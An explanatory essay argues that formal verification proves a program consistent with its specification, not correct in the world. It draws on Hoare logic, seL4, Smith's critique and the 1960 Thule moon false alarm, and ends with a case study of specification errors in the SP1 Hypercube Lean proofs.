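# Why formal verification shows conformity to a specification, not correctness in the real world

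## What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine checking the proof, that a program or hardware design satisfies a specification. A specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, but not how. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the practice to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Researchers have since verified a C compiler and the core of an operating system. Such a proof shows that the program agrees with its specification. People commonly call verified software "correct", but the proof only partly settles whether the program does what its owners want in the place where it runs.

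### A division program and its proof

A short program for dividing one whole number by another is enough to see what such a proof consists of. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, used it in 1969 to demonstrate his rules:

```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    (r := r − y;
     q := 1 + q)
```

The sign := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left. The program repeatedly subtracts y from x until the remainder, r, is smaller than y, and q counts the subtractions. If x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3, which gives 17 = 2 + 5 × 3.

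The specification is that, at the end, x equals r + y × q and r is less than y. Computer scientists write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. Here C is the program, P (the precondition) is a condition on the variables beforehand, and Q (the postcondition) is a condition on them afterwards. The triple is true if, whenever P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. For the division program the triple is

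{true} C {x = r + y × q and r < y}

where "true" in the first position means that the program may start from any values, as long as they are whole numbers from 0 upwards.

Proving it requires a rule for assignments and a rule for loops. The assignment rule works backwards. For Q to hold after X := E, Q with E in place of X must hold before it. So {X = 1} X := X + 1 {X = 2} is true, because replacing X by X + 1 in "X = 2" gives X + 1 = 2, which is equivalent to X = 1. *Hoare Logic and Model Checking* (Pichon-Pharabod, 2018) shows why the more natural forward version fails. If X starts at 0, that version would let one prove that 1 = 0 after the command X := 1.

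The loop rule needs an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. For division the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds before the loop starts because r is then x and q is 0. Suppose it holds at the start of a pass, with y ≤ r. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by 1 + q, so the assignment rule requires that x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q). The right-hand side simplifies to r + y × q, which equals x by supposition. The invariant therefore still holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, that is, when r < y. The invariant and r < y together give the postcondition.

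Hoare's fully formal proof takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a lemma or a rule of inference, and he calls it "excessively tedious". He also calls the theorem a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness. One reason is that the program may never finish. If y is 0, subtracting it never makes r smaller, so the loop runs forever, yet the triple is still true because it concerns only runs that finish. Such a triple expresses partial correctness. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, describes total correctness as partial correctness plus a proof that the program terminates. To prove total correctness for division, one strengthens the precondition to y > 0 and identifies a quantity that shrinks with every pass but cannot fall below zero, in this case r. Termination is not always this easy to prove. Gordon also gives a two-line loop that halves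 even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, and whether it stops for every starting value is a famous open problem.

### All inputs against some inputs

The argument never picked values for x and y, whereas testers must pick values and can check only a sample of them. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need almost six centuries to test them all. Larger programs are even harder to test exhaustively, because every branch can double the number of paths through the code. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, calculate that a very short program of 1,000 lines, with a two-way branch every ten lines, has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰.

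A test does have the advantage of running the real program on a real machine, compiler and chip included, whereas the proof above concerned a text and some axioms about arithmetic. Abramson and Pike (2011), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, use as epigraphs Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless for showing their absence, and Donald Knuth's warning about some code of his own, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". In 1969 Hoare expected proof to displace testing, but in *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) he calls setting the two in opposition his basic mistake.

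### What the machine checks

The proof for a five-line program took twelve lines, so nobody will read through the formal proof of an operating system. Verifiers instead use a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq. A person writes definitions, theorems and proofs in this software, which checks that every step follows from the axioms by a permitted rule. A machine can do this because the rules are patterns of symbols. Hoare noted that one can easily check whether a text fits the pattern of his assignment axiom, without knowing what the program is for.

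Finding the proof is harder than checking it. Pichon-Pharabod describes a process in which a person adds loop invariants to the program, a tool turns the program and specification into purely logical statements, an automated prover proves as many as it can, and a person proves the rest. This process cannot be fully automated for every program. As Symons and Horner recall, Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can verify every program against every specification. We can still prove things about a particular program, as the division example shows.

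The checker itself seems quite trustworthy. Isabelle's designers kept the part that has to be right small, and a separate small program can re-check its proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, written by people who have used Isabelle on a large scale, tells readers who worry about the proof to "be worried about the assumptions" instead. A proof assistant also cannot check whether the theorem is the one its user had in mind. *The Proof*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified seL4, says that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

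### From an abstract description to a detailed one

Real systems are too big for a single triple, and verifiers usually work through several descriptions of the same system, from the abstract to the detailed. Refinement is the relation between two neighbouring descriptions when every behaviour of the detailed one is a behaviour that the abstract one allows. Gordon's textbook version is concrete. He treats a specification as a set, namely the set of all programs that satisfy it:

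[P, Q] = all programs C that, started where P holds, terminate with Q true

The set of programs that satisfy the specification for division, with y > 0 as the precondition, includes repeated subtraction, schoolbook long division and infinitely many others. Refinement narrows this set one design decision at a time (begin with r := x, then use a loop with a particular invariant) until one program remains. That program has every property shared by all the programs in the original set.

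The best-known example on a real system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does and proved that the C code behaves as specified "and nothing more". For some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the binary they execute. The developers also proved security properties of the specification, such as that no application can change data without authorisation, and these properties also hold for the code. This chain of proofs starts with a specification in logic and ends with a mathematical model of how the binary behaves, so both ends are formal objects.

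### What a proof is worth

"Verified" can mean that a program has been proved never to divide by zero, or that all its behaviours have been proved to match a full specification. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, Andronick sorts such claims by the strength of the property and by the distance between the model and the real system.

seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists whole classes of error that a proof of functional correctness also rules out, provided that its assumptions hold. They include buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory and which attackers have long exploited. By their own count, the developers have had no functional correctness defects in the verified code, some 10,000 lines, since they completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, they report defects in unverified configurations of the kernel,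 and small ones in every class of code that the proof leaves out, such as the boot code. The unverified configurations include the multicore one, which is presumably harder to get right, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The developers of seL4 cite a study in which researchers outside the CompCert team used Csmith, a testing tool, to look for bugs in C compilers. CompCert is a compiler with a functional correctness proof. Its development version from early 2011 was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no case of wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

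Hoare pointed out in 1969 that a proved statement of what a subroutine does is the most exact documentation it could have, and that a programmer may replace the subroutine with any other that satisfies the same statement. A complete list of assumptions also shows a reviewer where to look, so they don't have to suspect every line equally.

### Verification, validation and what lies outside the proof

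Pichon-Pharabod starts his course by distinguishing programs that do not meet their specification from specifications that do not meet the programmers' expectations. Verification deals with the first problem. Validation deals with the second, by checking that the specification and the requirements behind it are the right ones. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report for the US aviation authority, counts mistakes in specifications among the faults that cause systems to fail. He treats validating a formal specification as a separate task, which covers internal consistency and "external fidelity". seL4's developers still test code they have already verified, partly to find out whether the kernel's interface is what they intended. Hoare conceded in 2009 that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

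A proof about a program does not show that the specification matches the intention behind it, that the specification's model matches the world, or that the machine executes the program text correctly. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in 1985 that a correctness proof therefore shows only that two descriptions agree.

Intention here means what the people who commission or design a system want from it, which they usually state informally if at all. Even the division program's specification doesn't fully capture the intention. A program that sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1, whatever their starting values, ends with x = r + y × q and r < y. It can satisfy the specification without doing any division because the postcondition mentions only the final values of x and y. Pichon-Pharabod shows the same flaw in a specification for finding the larger of two numbers and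 fixes it by giving the starting values separate names.

A model is a simplified description of the world or the machine, and people write the specification and the program in its terms. Suppose x stands for the litres of fuel in a tank and y for the litres an engine burns in an hour. Then q is the number of full hours left, if the gauge is right and the engine burns fuel at a steady rate. The theorem about C is true even if the gauge is broken. Abramson and Pike give the example of commercial aircraft, whose fault-tolerant systems can mask only a certain number and kind of component faults. Engineers can prove that such a system meets its specification as long as the faults stay within that limit, but there is only some probability that they will, so the system's correctness is also only probable to some degree.

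A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it. Hoare's axioms for whole numbers are true of both the infinite series that mathematicians use and a computer's finite one. They hold whether the computer halts when a sum grows too large, stays at its largest number or wraps round to 0, so the division proof applies to all three designs. A program that relies on one of those designs needs an extra axiom, and the proof then covers only machines that satisfy it. Hoare's method also requires the implementation of the programming language to conform to the axioms used in the proof. He hoped that people would one day prove this too, for both the compiler and the circuits, so that confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". seL4's developers have extended their proof to the binary on some processors, but they still assume that the hardware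 works as they have modelled it. They note that a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory is enough to invalidate the proof's predictions.

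## The argument that a proof shows only consistency between two descriptions

Before anyone can prove a program correct, somebody has to write a formal specification of what the program should do. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that because what people require of a program is informal and the program is formal, there must be a transition between them, and the transition must itself be informal. Verifiers can make this transition early or late, but they can't prove that they made it correctly. To prove that a specification captures what people want, they would need a formal statement of what people want, and they would then have to show that this statement was accurate too.

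De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were "distressed" to find that others disputed it. As self-described antiformalists, they didn't object to an informal step, so they didn't count it against verification. Their main objection was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, retelling and reusing its proof, and that nobody will ever read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program. They also held that nobody could verify a system large enough to do real work, but seL4 and CompCert are counterexamples. Their remark about the informal step still holds because it doesn't depend on the state of the tools.

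### From acting in the world to comparing two texts

Smith (1985), who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford, made a longer argument in *The Limits of Correctness*. He wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war at a congress of physicians in Budapest. The United States was then planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a missile defence that would need an estimated ten million lines of code or more. Verification at the time extended to programs of a few hundred lines. Smith chose an argument that did not depend on this difference in size and would still apply if the tools caught up.

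1. Computers act in the world. They land aircraft, give patients drugs and control radars. Against theorists who treat them as pure mathematics, Smith points out that "we plug them in".
2. They act through models. Whoever designs a system for giving drugs has to decide how the body absorbs a drug: in proportion to the patient's weight, perhaps, or to body surface area, or by some function of weight, age and sex. The program then calculates with those numbers and has nothing else to go on.
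3. Every model leaves things out. The drug model ignores the patient's taste in music, and it has to ignore most things to be of any use. Some omissions matter. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often fail to detect bicycles, and Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the other road's light turned green.
4. The specification and the program both use the model's terms. A specification for a milk round might require one delivery to each store over the shortest total distance. The program gives the route: four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocery, and so on. Both are about stores, blocks and distances, and if the model has no closed roads then neither text can mention one.
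5. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore relates the two texts to each other. It would go through equally well if the model they share were wrong about the world.

A diagram in the paper has three boxes in a row, with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Despite its name, the field of logic called model theory covers only the left-hand relation, between a description or program and the model. In the division example, model theory defines when "x = r + y × q" is true of four given numbers. Whether x is the number of litres in the tank depends on the right-hand relation, and Smith writes that "we have no theory" of that. Logicians developed their techniques largely for mathematics, whose subject matter is itself abstract, so they seldom had to ask how a model fits anything else.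 In lecture notes from the year before, *Semantics, Mind, and Failure* (1984), Smith warned that mathematical objects are poor material for building intuitions about meaning, because with them the model and the world are the same thing.

### Relative consistency in place of correctness

Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency". He thought the word "correctness" was "somewhere between misleading and immoral" because it implies that the specification is a standard for judging the program. When a proof attempt fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Specifications of real systems are long formal texts with bugs of their own, and people who attempt a proof almost always end up adjusting both the program and the specification until they agree.

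De Millo and colleagues had drawn a harsher conclusion from the same habit. They thought that showing that two texts agree has value only if people derived the texts independently, and that they are no longer independent once somebody has edited each with the other in mind. Smith thought the exercise was useful because anyone who tries to construct a proof has to spell out the model, and often finds bugs while doing so.

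Smith concludes that simulation also tests only the left-hand relation, because the people who build the simulator work from a model. To test a missile-warning radar, they will feed it simulated missiles, but they will add a simulated moon only if they have thought of the moon. Testing a system where it will be used is different, because there it meets conditions the designers forgot, but Star Wars could not be tested that way short of a nuclear war.

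### Factoring a number

Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B. Its specification is that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, runs it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, and the program will return 1 and C for every input. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgot to write that down. Adding A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 excludes this answer, but the next version might return −1 and −14.

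One can carry the repairs further than Smith did:

| Specification for A and B, given C | An answer it allows |
|---|---|
| A × B = C | 1 and 14 |
| A × B = C, and neither A nor B is 1 | −1 and −14 |
| A × B = C, and A and B both lie strictly between 1 and C | 3.5 and 4 |
| The same, and A and B are whole numbers | 2 and 7, but nothing at all if C is 13 |
| The same, with the precondition that C is a whole number greater than 1 and not prime | 2 and 7 |

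No program that always finishes can meet the fourth version, because it can't be satisfied when C is prime. A program that searches forever in that case can still be partially correct. The precondition in the last row solves this by requiring whoever calls the program to make sure beforehand that C isn't prime. The programmer could instead have the program report that a number is prime. Neither repair is logically better, so the choice depends on what the program's users need.

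Smith attributes bugs like this to sloppiness about the model, which seems wrong here. The model is ordinary arithmetic, and it correctly gives 14 for −1 × −14. The error was in the step from intention to specification, which De Millo and colleagues had already pointed to. So Smith's paper deals with two separate gaps, one between intention and specification and the other between model and world. His diagram shows only the gap between model and world, because it has no box for intentions.

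### The moon over Thule

Smith's example of a model that didn't fit the world is a false alarm on 5 October 1960. The radar station at Thule, Greenland, was the first in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the United States was building to get at least 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet attack. According to Smith, the station indicated that a large contingent of missiles was heading for the United States. An informal threat-assessment conference doubted the warning because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. Smith sees no reason to think that a correctness proof would have revealed the problem, because the specification would have been based on the same model of the sky as the program.

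His source was a book that cited newspaper stories from December 1960. Later histories confirm the alarm and its cause but give a different account of how it ended. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command, records that the moon triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Staff there treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact sites followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and adds that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false. Neither account of the incident mentions Khrushchev.

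Time's *Reaching for the Moon* gives a more dramatic version, with a "frantic flap" spreading over the continent and bombers poised on the runways, although it also reports that the radars "worked up to every specification". *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others describe panic. The official studies are probably better evidence of what the staff did, though a military writing its own history has some reason to make its officers look calm.

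In Smith's version of how the alarm ended, people avoided disaster by using knowledge that no model of a radar would contain. In the official version, they noticed that the system's outputs were inconsistent with each other. A specification could have required that check, for instance by allowing no top-level alarm without predicted impact points, even if its writers had never thought of the moon. That rule might also have delayed the warning of a real attack. So designers can guard against some of what their model leaves out if they expect it to be incomplete.

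The designers had come quite close to anticipating the problem. According to Ray, the 1957 requirement for the system included rejecting false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The designers had also planned tracking radars for Thule, partly to reduce false alarms, but limited funds had delayed them, and the station had been operational for only four days. The model left out the moon even though radar engineers knew about moon echoes. According to a Pentagon review, ODDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), receiving such an echo had been considered remarkable a few years earlier, but by 1961 the echoes were a nuisance.

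Smith's paper ends with the warning that "there will always be another moon-rise", and Ray's history supports this. After engineers had screened out the moon, test equipment and vehicles near the radar reflectors caused false alarms. Satellites and their fragments then caused more, which needed a separate fix in July 1961.

Some of Smith's other anecdotes are less reliable, though his argument does not depend on them. Smith writes that an attempt to override the moon problem failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable, whereas Ray mentions only fishing trawlers cutting cables. Smith also repeats a press story about an operator who mounted a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls a distortion. In November 1979, software that simulated an attack for a test somehow reached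 the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. Smith's story of a faulty chip is reliable. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip put twos in place of zeros, so messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines.

### The refrigerator contract

More careful designers might have thought of the moon, but Smith doubts that care is enough. He gives the example of a company that wants an outside supplier to build a refrigerator and needs a specification so exact that the company will be happy with anything that meets it. The first draft requires an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A suitably cool plastic bag might meet these requirements, and so might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or shoots projectiles when somebody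 opens the door.

The draft also excludes refrigerators that work properly. If a customer puts a running toaster inside or pulls out the plug, the temperature leaves the permitted range and the machine no longer meets its specification. To handle such complaints, the company would have to specify proper use, which means modelling kitchens and customers as well as the appliance. Suppliers can work from ordinary contracts because they read them with common sense, but a proof checker has only the text.

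Even a complete specification would raise the question of whose intention it should capture. Smith imagines a chain of command in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals, the computer companies ask for a response to six kinds of radar pattern, and a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. That program may do exactly what the technician intended and still bring the people no closer to peace. The notes in *Semantics, Mind, and Failure* add that "what we intend" could mean what we would have intended if we had thought about it, what we would intend with hindsight, or what we ought to have intended, and a verifier has no access to any of these.

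Smith prefers to ask whether a system is reliable. We call a person's actions correct or incorrect, but we hope the person is reliable, meaning they have the experience and judgement to cope when their instructions stop fitting the situation. A soldier who follows an order to kill women and children faces a court martial, so we evidently don't want people to obey a specification blindly. Programs, too, mostly earn acceptance by working well enough for long enough in use. De Millo and colleagues had also recommended reliability in the engineer's sense, which never means perfection. Their example was a program for synthesising organic chemicals, which works if it synthesises the chemical, and no proof could improve on that test.

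This standard suits systems that can tolerate occasional failures. It is little use for a missile defence, whose first real test would be a war. Smith therefore suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. He thought making a person decide within a few seconds was just as alarming as leaving the decision to a computer, since people also reason from partial models.

### Old news, all engineering, or only a word

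Verification researchers could reply that they already knew this. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, claims that almost everybody in software engineering accepts that a correctness proof doesn't guarantee that a program does what we intend. In 1969 Hoare had offered his method for cases where the user's intentions can be described rigorously in assertions. Yet ten years later De Millo and colleagues found people who disputed the informal step. They also quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". Designers who kept the limits of a proof in mind would hardly have made that choice. Ladkin's claim was probably true by 1996 and less so in 1985. It is a reason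 to think Smith's argument was less original, though Ladkin accepts its conclusion.

A more serious worry is that the argument proves too much. Engineers also design bridges with partial models, and we drive over them. Smith accepts that all reasoning rests on partial models. But if all models are partial, we can't use partiality to decide which systems to worry about. A drug model that ignores musical taste and a radar model that ignores the moon both leave something out, but only the radar model caused trouble. Smith grants that models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways and that the one at Thule failed in "a crucial and relevant way". Finding the crucial omissions takes knowledge of the particular system. His only general guidance comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who held that modelling is most likely to succeed in "systematic domains", such as warehouse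 stocks or the flight paths of airliners, where the objects and relations are regular and well defined. It is less likely to succeed where much depends on what people decide to do.

So the argument supports the claim that the proof adds no evidence about how well the model fits the world. Bridge builders get that evidence from load tests and from centuries of building bridges, and they don't usually describe a stress calculation as proof that a bridge will stand. The argument gives no reason to trust a verified program less than a bridge, or less than an unverified program.

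The complaint might still be only about a word. Ladkin thinks the meaning of "verification" is a topic for committee meetings, and he defines a program as correct if it fulfils a given specification. On that definition correctness and relative consistency are the same thing, and nobody has claimed anything false. But he doesn't keep to that definition when he answers Smith, who had asked whether we could sleep more easily if all these military systems "could all be proven correct". Ladkin replies "I sure would", because if there is a proof that a system is correct then it is correct. By his own definition, the proof would show only that the programs fulfil their specifications, and the programs at Thule may well have done so on the night of the alarm. Perhaps he was imagining a proof that covered the requirements too, but verifiers don't produce that for a missile-warning system. His comfort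 comes from the everyday meaning of "correct", and Smith wanted a new name because people slip from the technical meaning to the everyday one.

### Whether every program depends on a model

Ladkin's main target is the premise that computers always act through models. He distinguishes two things that people call models. One is a facsimile, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, which is a separate object that shares some properties with the real aircraft and differs in others, such as size. The other is an abstraction, such as the number five when there are five oranges in a bowl. The number leaves out colour and taste, but it isn't a distorted copy of the oranges. Similarly, if he says that his jacket is red, leaving out the pockets doesn't make the statement false. Smith had written that every act of abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, and Ladkin rightly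 objects that Smith asserts this without arguing for it.

Leaving something out of a description can cause an accident even when every statement in it is true. Strong echoes were indeed coming from above the horizon that night, but inferring missiles from them was a mistake, because that inference is safe only if nothing else up there returns similar echoes. An incomplete description becomes dangerous when a program treats whatever the description omits as absent. Smith can therefore drop the talk of violence and keep the premise that every model leaves things out.

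Ladkin also adapts George Berkeley's argument against John Locke's theory of perception. If we perceived only our ideas of objects, we could not tell whether those ideas resembled the objects. Likewise, if designers could reach the world only through models, they could never judge how well a model fits. But anyone can compare the wind-tunnel model with the real aircraft, so designers must have some direct access to the world, and at least sometimes they could describe it directly in a specification. This argument works against the view that we can reach the world only through models, but Smith doesn't hold that view. He describes an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt and uses cameras or force sensors to check how well its internal model matched the wheel, and he objects that a proof includes no such check.

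Ladkin is right that programs about mathematics itself are an exception. A program for the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers has a purely mathematical requirement, and people can prove rigorously that the requirement is right. Smith had more or less allowed for this by calling the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. The exception refutes any claim that a proof can never show that a program meets its requirement. However, the factoring program is also mathematical, and its specification was wrong several times over. Ladkin agrees that mistakes in requirements can be hard to detect even in mathematical programs.

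For systems that depend on hardware or people, Ladkin recommends including that dependence in the statement to be proved. Instead of proving that a system satisfies P, one proves that either the hardware has failed or the system satisfies P. For an aircraft, one proves that the system behaves in a specified way if the pilots follow their procedures; he reports that parts of the Airbus A320's operating manual already exist in formal notation. Like the precondition that C must not be prime, these conditions make a theorem provable by leaving someone else to ensure that they hold. They also help with diagnosis: if the first statement is true but P is false, the hardware has failed, and one should call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. (The philosopher James Fetzer separately made the stronger argument that proofs cannot apply to physical machines at all.) Ladkin finds no similar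 way to handle mistaken requirements, and he calls requirements "the logical weak point".

That brings Ladkin close to Smith on the systems Smith was discussing. Ladkin allows that every computer system involves a model in a loose sense of the word, but dismisses this as "uninterestingly true". The loose sense is enough for the conclusion about proofs, which requires only that people choose terms for describing the world, that those terms leave things out, and that the specification and the program share them. The conclusion does not depend on whether abstraction always distorts, or on whether anyone could ever have a theory of how models relate to the world. Smith said only that nobody had such a theory in 1985, which Ladkin points out is weaker than saying nobody could. Researchers have since learned to write formal statements about the world alongside the specification, and can use them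 to prove things about aircraft and runways. These results depend on the statements being true, which someone still has to check by inspecting the actual runway.

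## The ways a specification can be wrong

Smith's factoring specification allowed answers that the programmer didn't want. Specifications can also be wrong in other ways, and the kind of error matters because some errors make a proof fail while others let it succeed. The developers of mlkem-native, a cryptographic library, ask whether the formal specification in their own proofs captures what they want to say about the real system. A specification can fail to do this in at least five ways, and the simple task of sorting a list of numbers can illustrate them all.

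### Five ways to misspecify a sort

Someone who wants a sorting program might specify only that every number in the output must be no greater than the number after it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The task is underspecified, meaning that programs nobody wants also satisfy the specification. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in the input and the output. Requiring only that every number in one list appear somewhere in the other would allow a program to turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. For plain numbers, the ordering and counting requirements together permit exactly one output for each input.

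If a specification requires only that a program sort emails by sender, more than one output can satisfy it. Two emails from the same person may come out in either order, so a user who had already arranged them by date may find that each sender's emails are no longer in date order. Whether that is an error depends on what the user wanted. Designers often leave such choices open on purpose, so a specification is underspecified only if it allows a program that its owners would reject.

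A theorem is vacuous when its assumptions can never all be true. Suppose one person adds the precondition that the list has at most 100 items, and a colleague adds that it has at least 1,000. No list can satisfy both, so one can prove the Hoare triple for any program, including one that does nothing. The factoring specification that required proper factors of a prime had an impossible postcondition instead.

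More often, the assumptions can all be true but exclude cases that come up in use, so the specification is too narrow. If a precondition rules out repeated numbers, a program that crashes on 2, 2, 1 can still satisfy the specification. Narrow assumptions are often reasonable, as y > 0 was for the division program, but they cause trouble when people rely on the theorem without knowing about them.

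A specification is false if, for some input, it requires something other than what people want. For example, an author who wants ascending order but types ≥ instead of ≤ has specified descending order. If the program sorts properly, nobody can complete a sound proof that it meets this specification, and the failed attempt gives someone a reason to check both the program and the specification. By contrast, a correct program satisfies an underspecified, vacuous or narrow specification, so the proof succeeds and nobody checks further. A proof attempt exposes a false specification only if the programmer understood the task independently. A programmer who faithfully implements descending order will get a proof too, which is why De Millo and colleagues cared so much about whether people had derived the program and the specification separately.

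Even a specification that fixes the output exactly can omit something else that matters. For example, a program can sort a list by trying its possible orderings one after another until one is in order. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion a second takes 77 years. The program is still totally correct, because a Hoare triple has no term for seconds, for bytes of memory, or for a copy of the list that the program sends to a stranger. Adding a clause in the same terms can repair an underspecified specification, but covering these omissions requires new terms.

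Cryptographers worry about timing because an attacker who measures how long a computation takes may learn something about the secret key. The mlkem-native developers therefore prove that how their assembly code runs does not depend on secrets, as well as that it computes the right function and is memory-safe. For their C code, they prove only that it is memory-safe and type-safe and avoids undefined behaviour, so it could return a wrong number and still satisfy everything they have proved about it.

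### Sixty-two instructions in SP1 Hypercube

In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it had worked with Nethermind, a security firm, to verify the core of SP1 Hypercube in Lean. SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, which others can check instead of repeating the run. Specialists also call this certificate a proof, but it covers a single run, whereas the Lean proofs are about the machine. The announcement covered 62 opcodes, or types of machine instruction. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), a review for the Ethereum Foundation, reports that 51 of them have complete, correct proofs.

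The instructions belong to RISC-V, an open standard for processors, whose maintainers publish a formal model of what each instruction does. Succinct and Nethermind used that model as their specification. Inside SP1, each executed instruction becomes a row of numbers, and the certificate shows that the row satisfies a set of polynomial equations, the constraints. A typical theorem has three assumptions:

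1. The numbers in the row satisfy the constraints.
2. The row represents a real instruction and not padding.
3. The row matches the state of the machine before the instruction.

The conclusion is that SP1 and the RISC-V model then reach the same state. This property, called soundness, means that nobody can get a certificate for a wrong step. The project did not try to prove completeness, the property that every correct step can get a certificate.

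The theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares a register with a constant, was vacuous. Somebody had copied code from a related instruction and left in a declaration that one number in the row is 0. Fifty lines later, the theorem assumes that the same number is 1. Lean adds such declarations to theorems automatically, so a person reading the theorem on its own would not have seen the contradiction. Lean's checker correctly accepted the proof, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. Once the reviewers had removed the stray declaration, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly from the start. But if somebody had later broken SLTI by accident, Lean would still have accepted the old theorem.

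Four of the instructions that load data from memory had false specifications. LH and LHU load two bytes and LW and LWU load four, but all four specifications had the RISC-V model load only one. The proofs were also incomplete because they depended on lemmas marked `sorry`, a Lean keyword that makes the software accept a statement without proof. Gunton writes that even with those lemmas finished, the proofs "would be proving the wrong thing". But if SP1 does load two bytes when it should, a theorem equating this with loading one byte is false, so presumably nobody could have finished its proof.

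JALR adds a constant to the number in a register and jumps to the resulting address. RISC-V requires the processor to set the lowest bit of the sum to 0 before it jumps. SP1 left out this step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1,001, a RISC-V processor jumps to address 1,000, but the part of SP1 that produces certificates crashed. The theorem for JALR assumes that the unmodified sum is a multiple of 4, so it doesn't cover this case. Reviewers found the bug by running the standard RISC-V certification tests, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so few users are likely to have encountered the bug.

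The theorem would have missed the bug even without the assumption. The constraints reject any row in which the sum is not a multiple of 4, and the theorem applies only to rows that satisfy the constraints. According to a comment in the Lean code, one could prove the assumption from the constraints of a newer version of SP1. Doing so would have removed the assumption but left the crash. Catching the crash would have required a completeness theorem. The specification was therefore too narrow, and it also did not cover availability, which seems the more serious fault. Gunton describes the bug as outside the project's scope, but adds that an attacker might use such a crash to deny service.

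The theorems for the branch instructions also assume that addresses are multiples of 4, although the standard requires only multiples of 2. Gunton counts those theorems as correct because, on a machine like SP1 that lacks RISC-V's compressed instructions, the stricter assumption excludes no program with well-defined behaviour. The two assumptions look almost the same in the code, so a reviewer has to work out which programs each one excludes. The proofs also take as an axiom that SP1's own memory-protection feature is off. The theorems therefore do not cover runs with the feature on, when some rows may not be subject to the check that an instruction belongs to the loaded program.

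The eleven opcodes missing from the count had different faults:

| Opcodes | What was wrong | Was the specification at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| SLTI | Contradictory assumptions | Yes: vacuous |
| JALR | An assumption excluded valid jumps | Yes: too narrow |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Byte width, and unfinished proofs | Yes: false |
| LB, LBU | Unfinished proofs | No |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | No theorem | No |

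An unfinished proof is much easier to find than a wrong specification. Anyone can search the files for `sorry`, or compare them with the announcement to find a missing theorem, but nothing marks a width of 1 as a mistake. Alex Hicks found the SLTI and load errors after the JALR bug became known, by having an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V standard.

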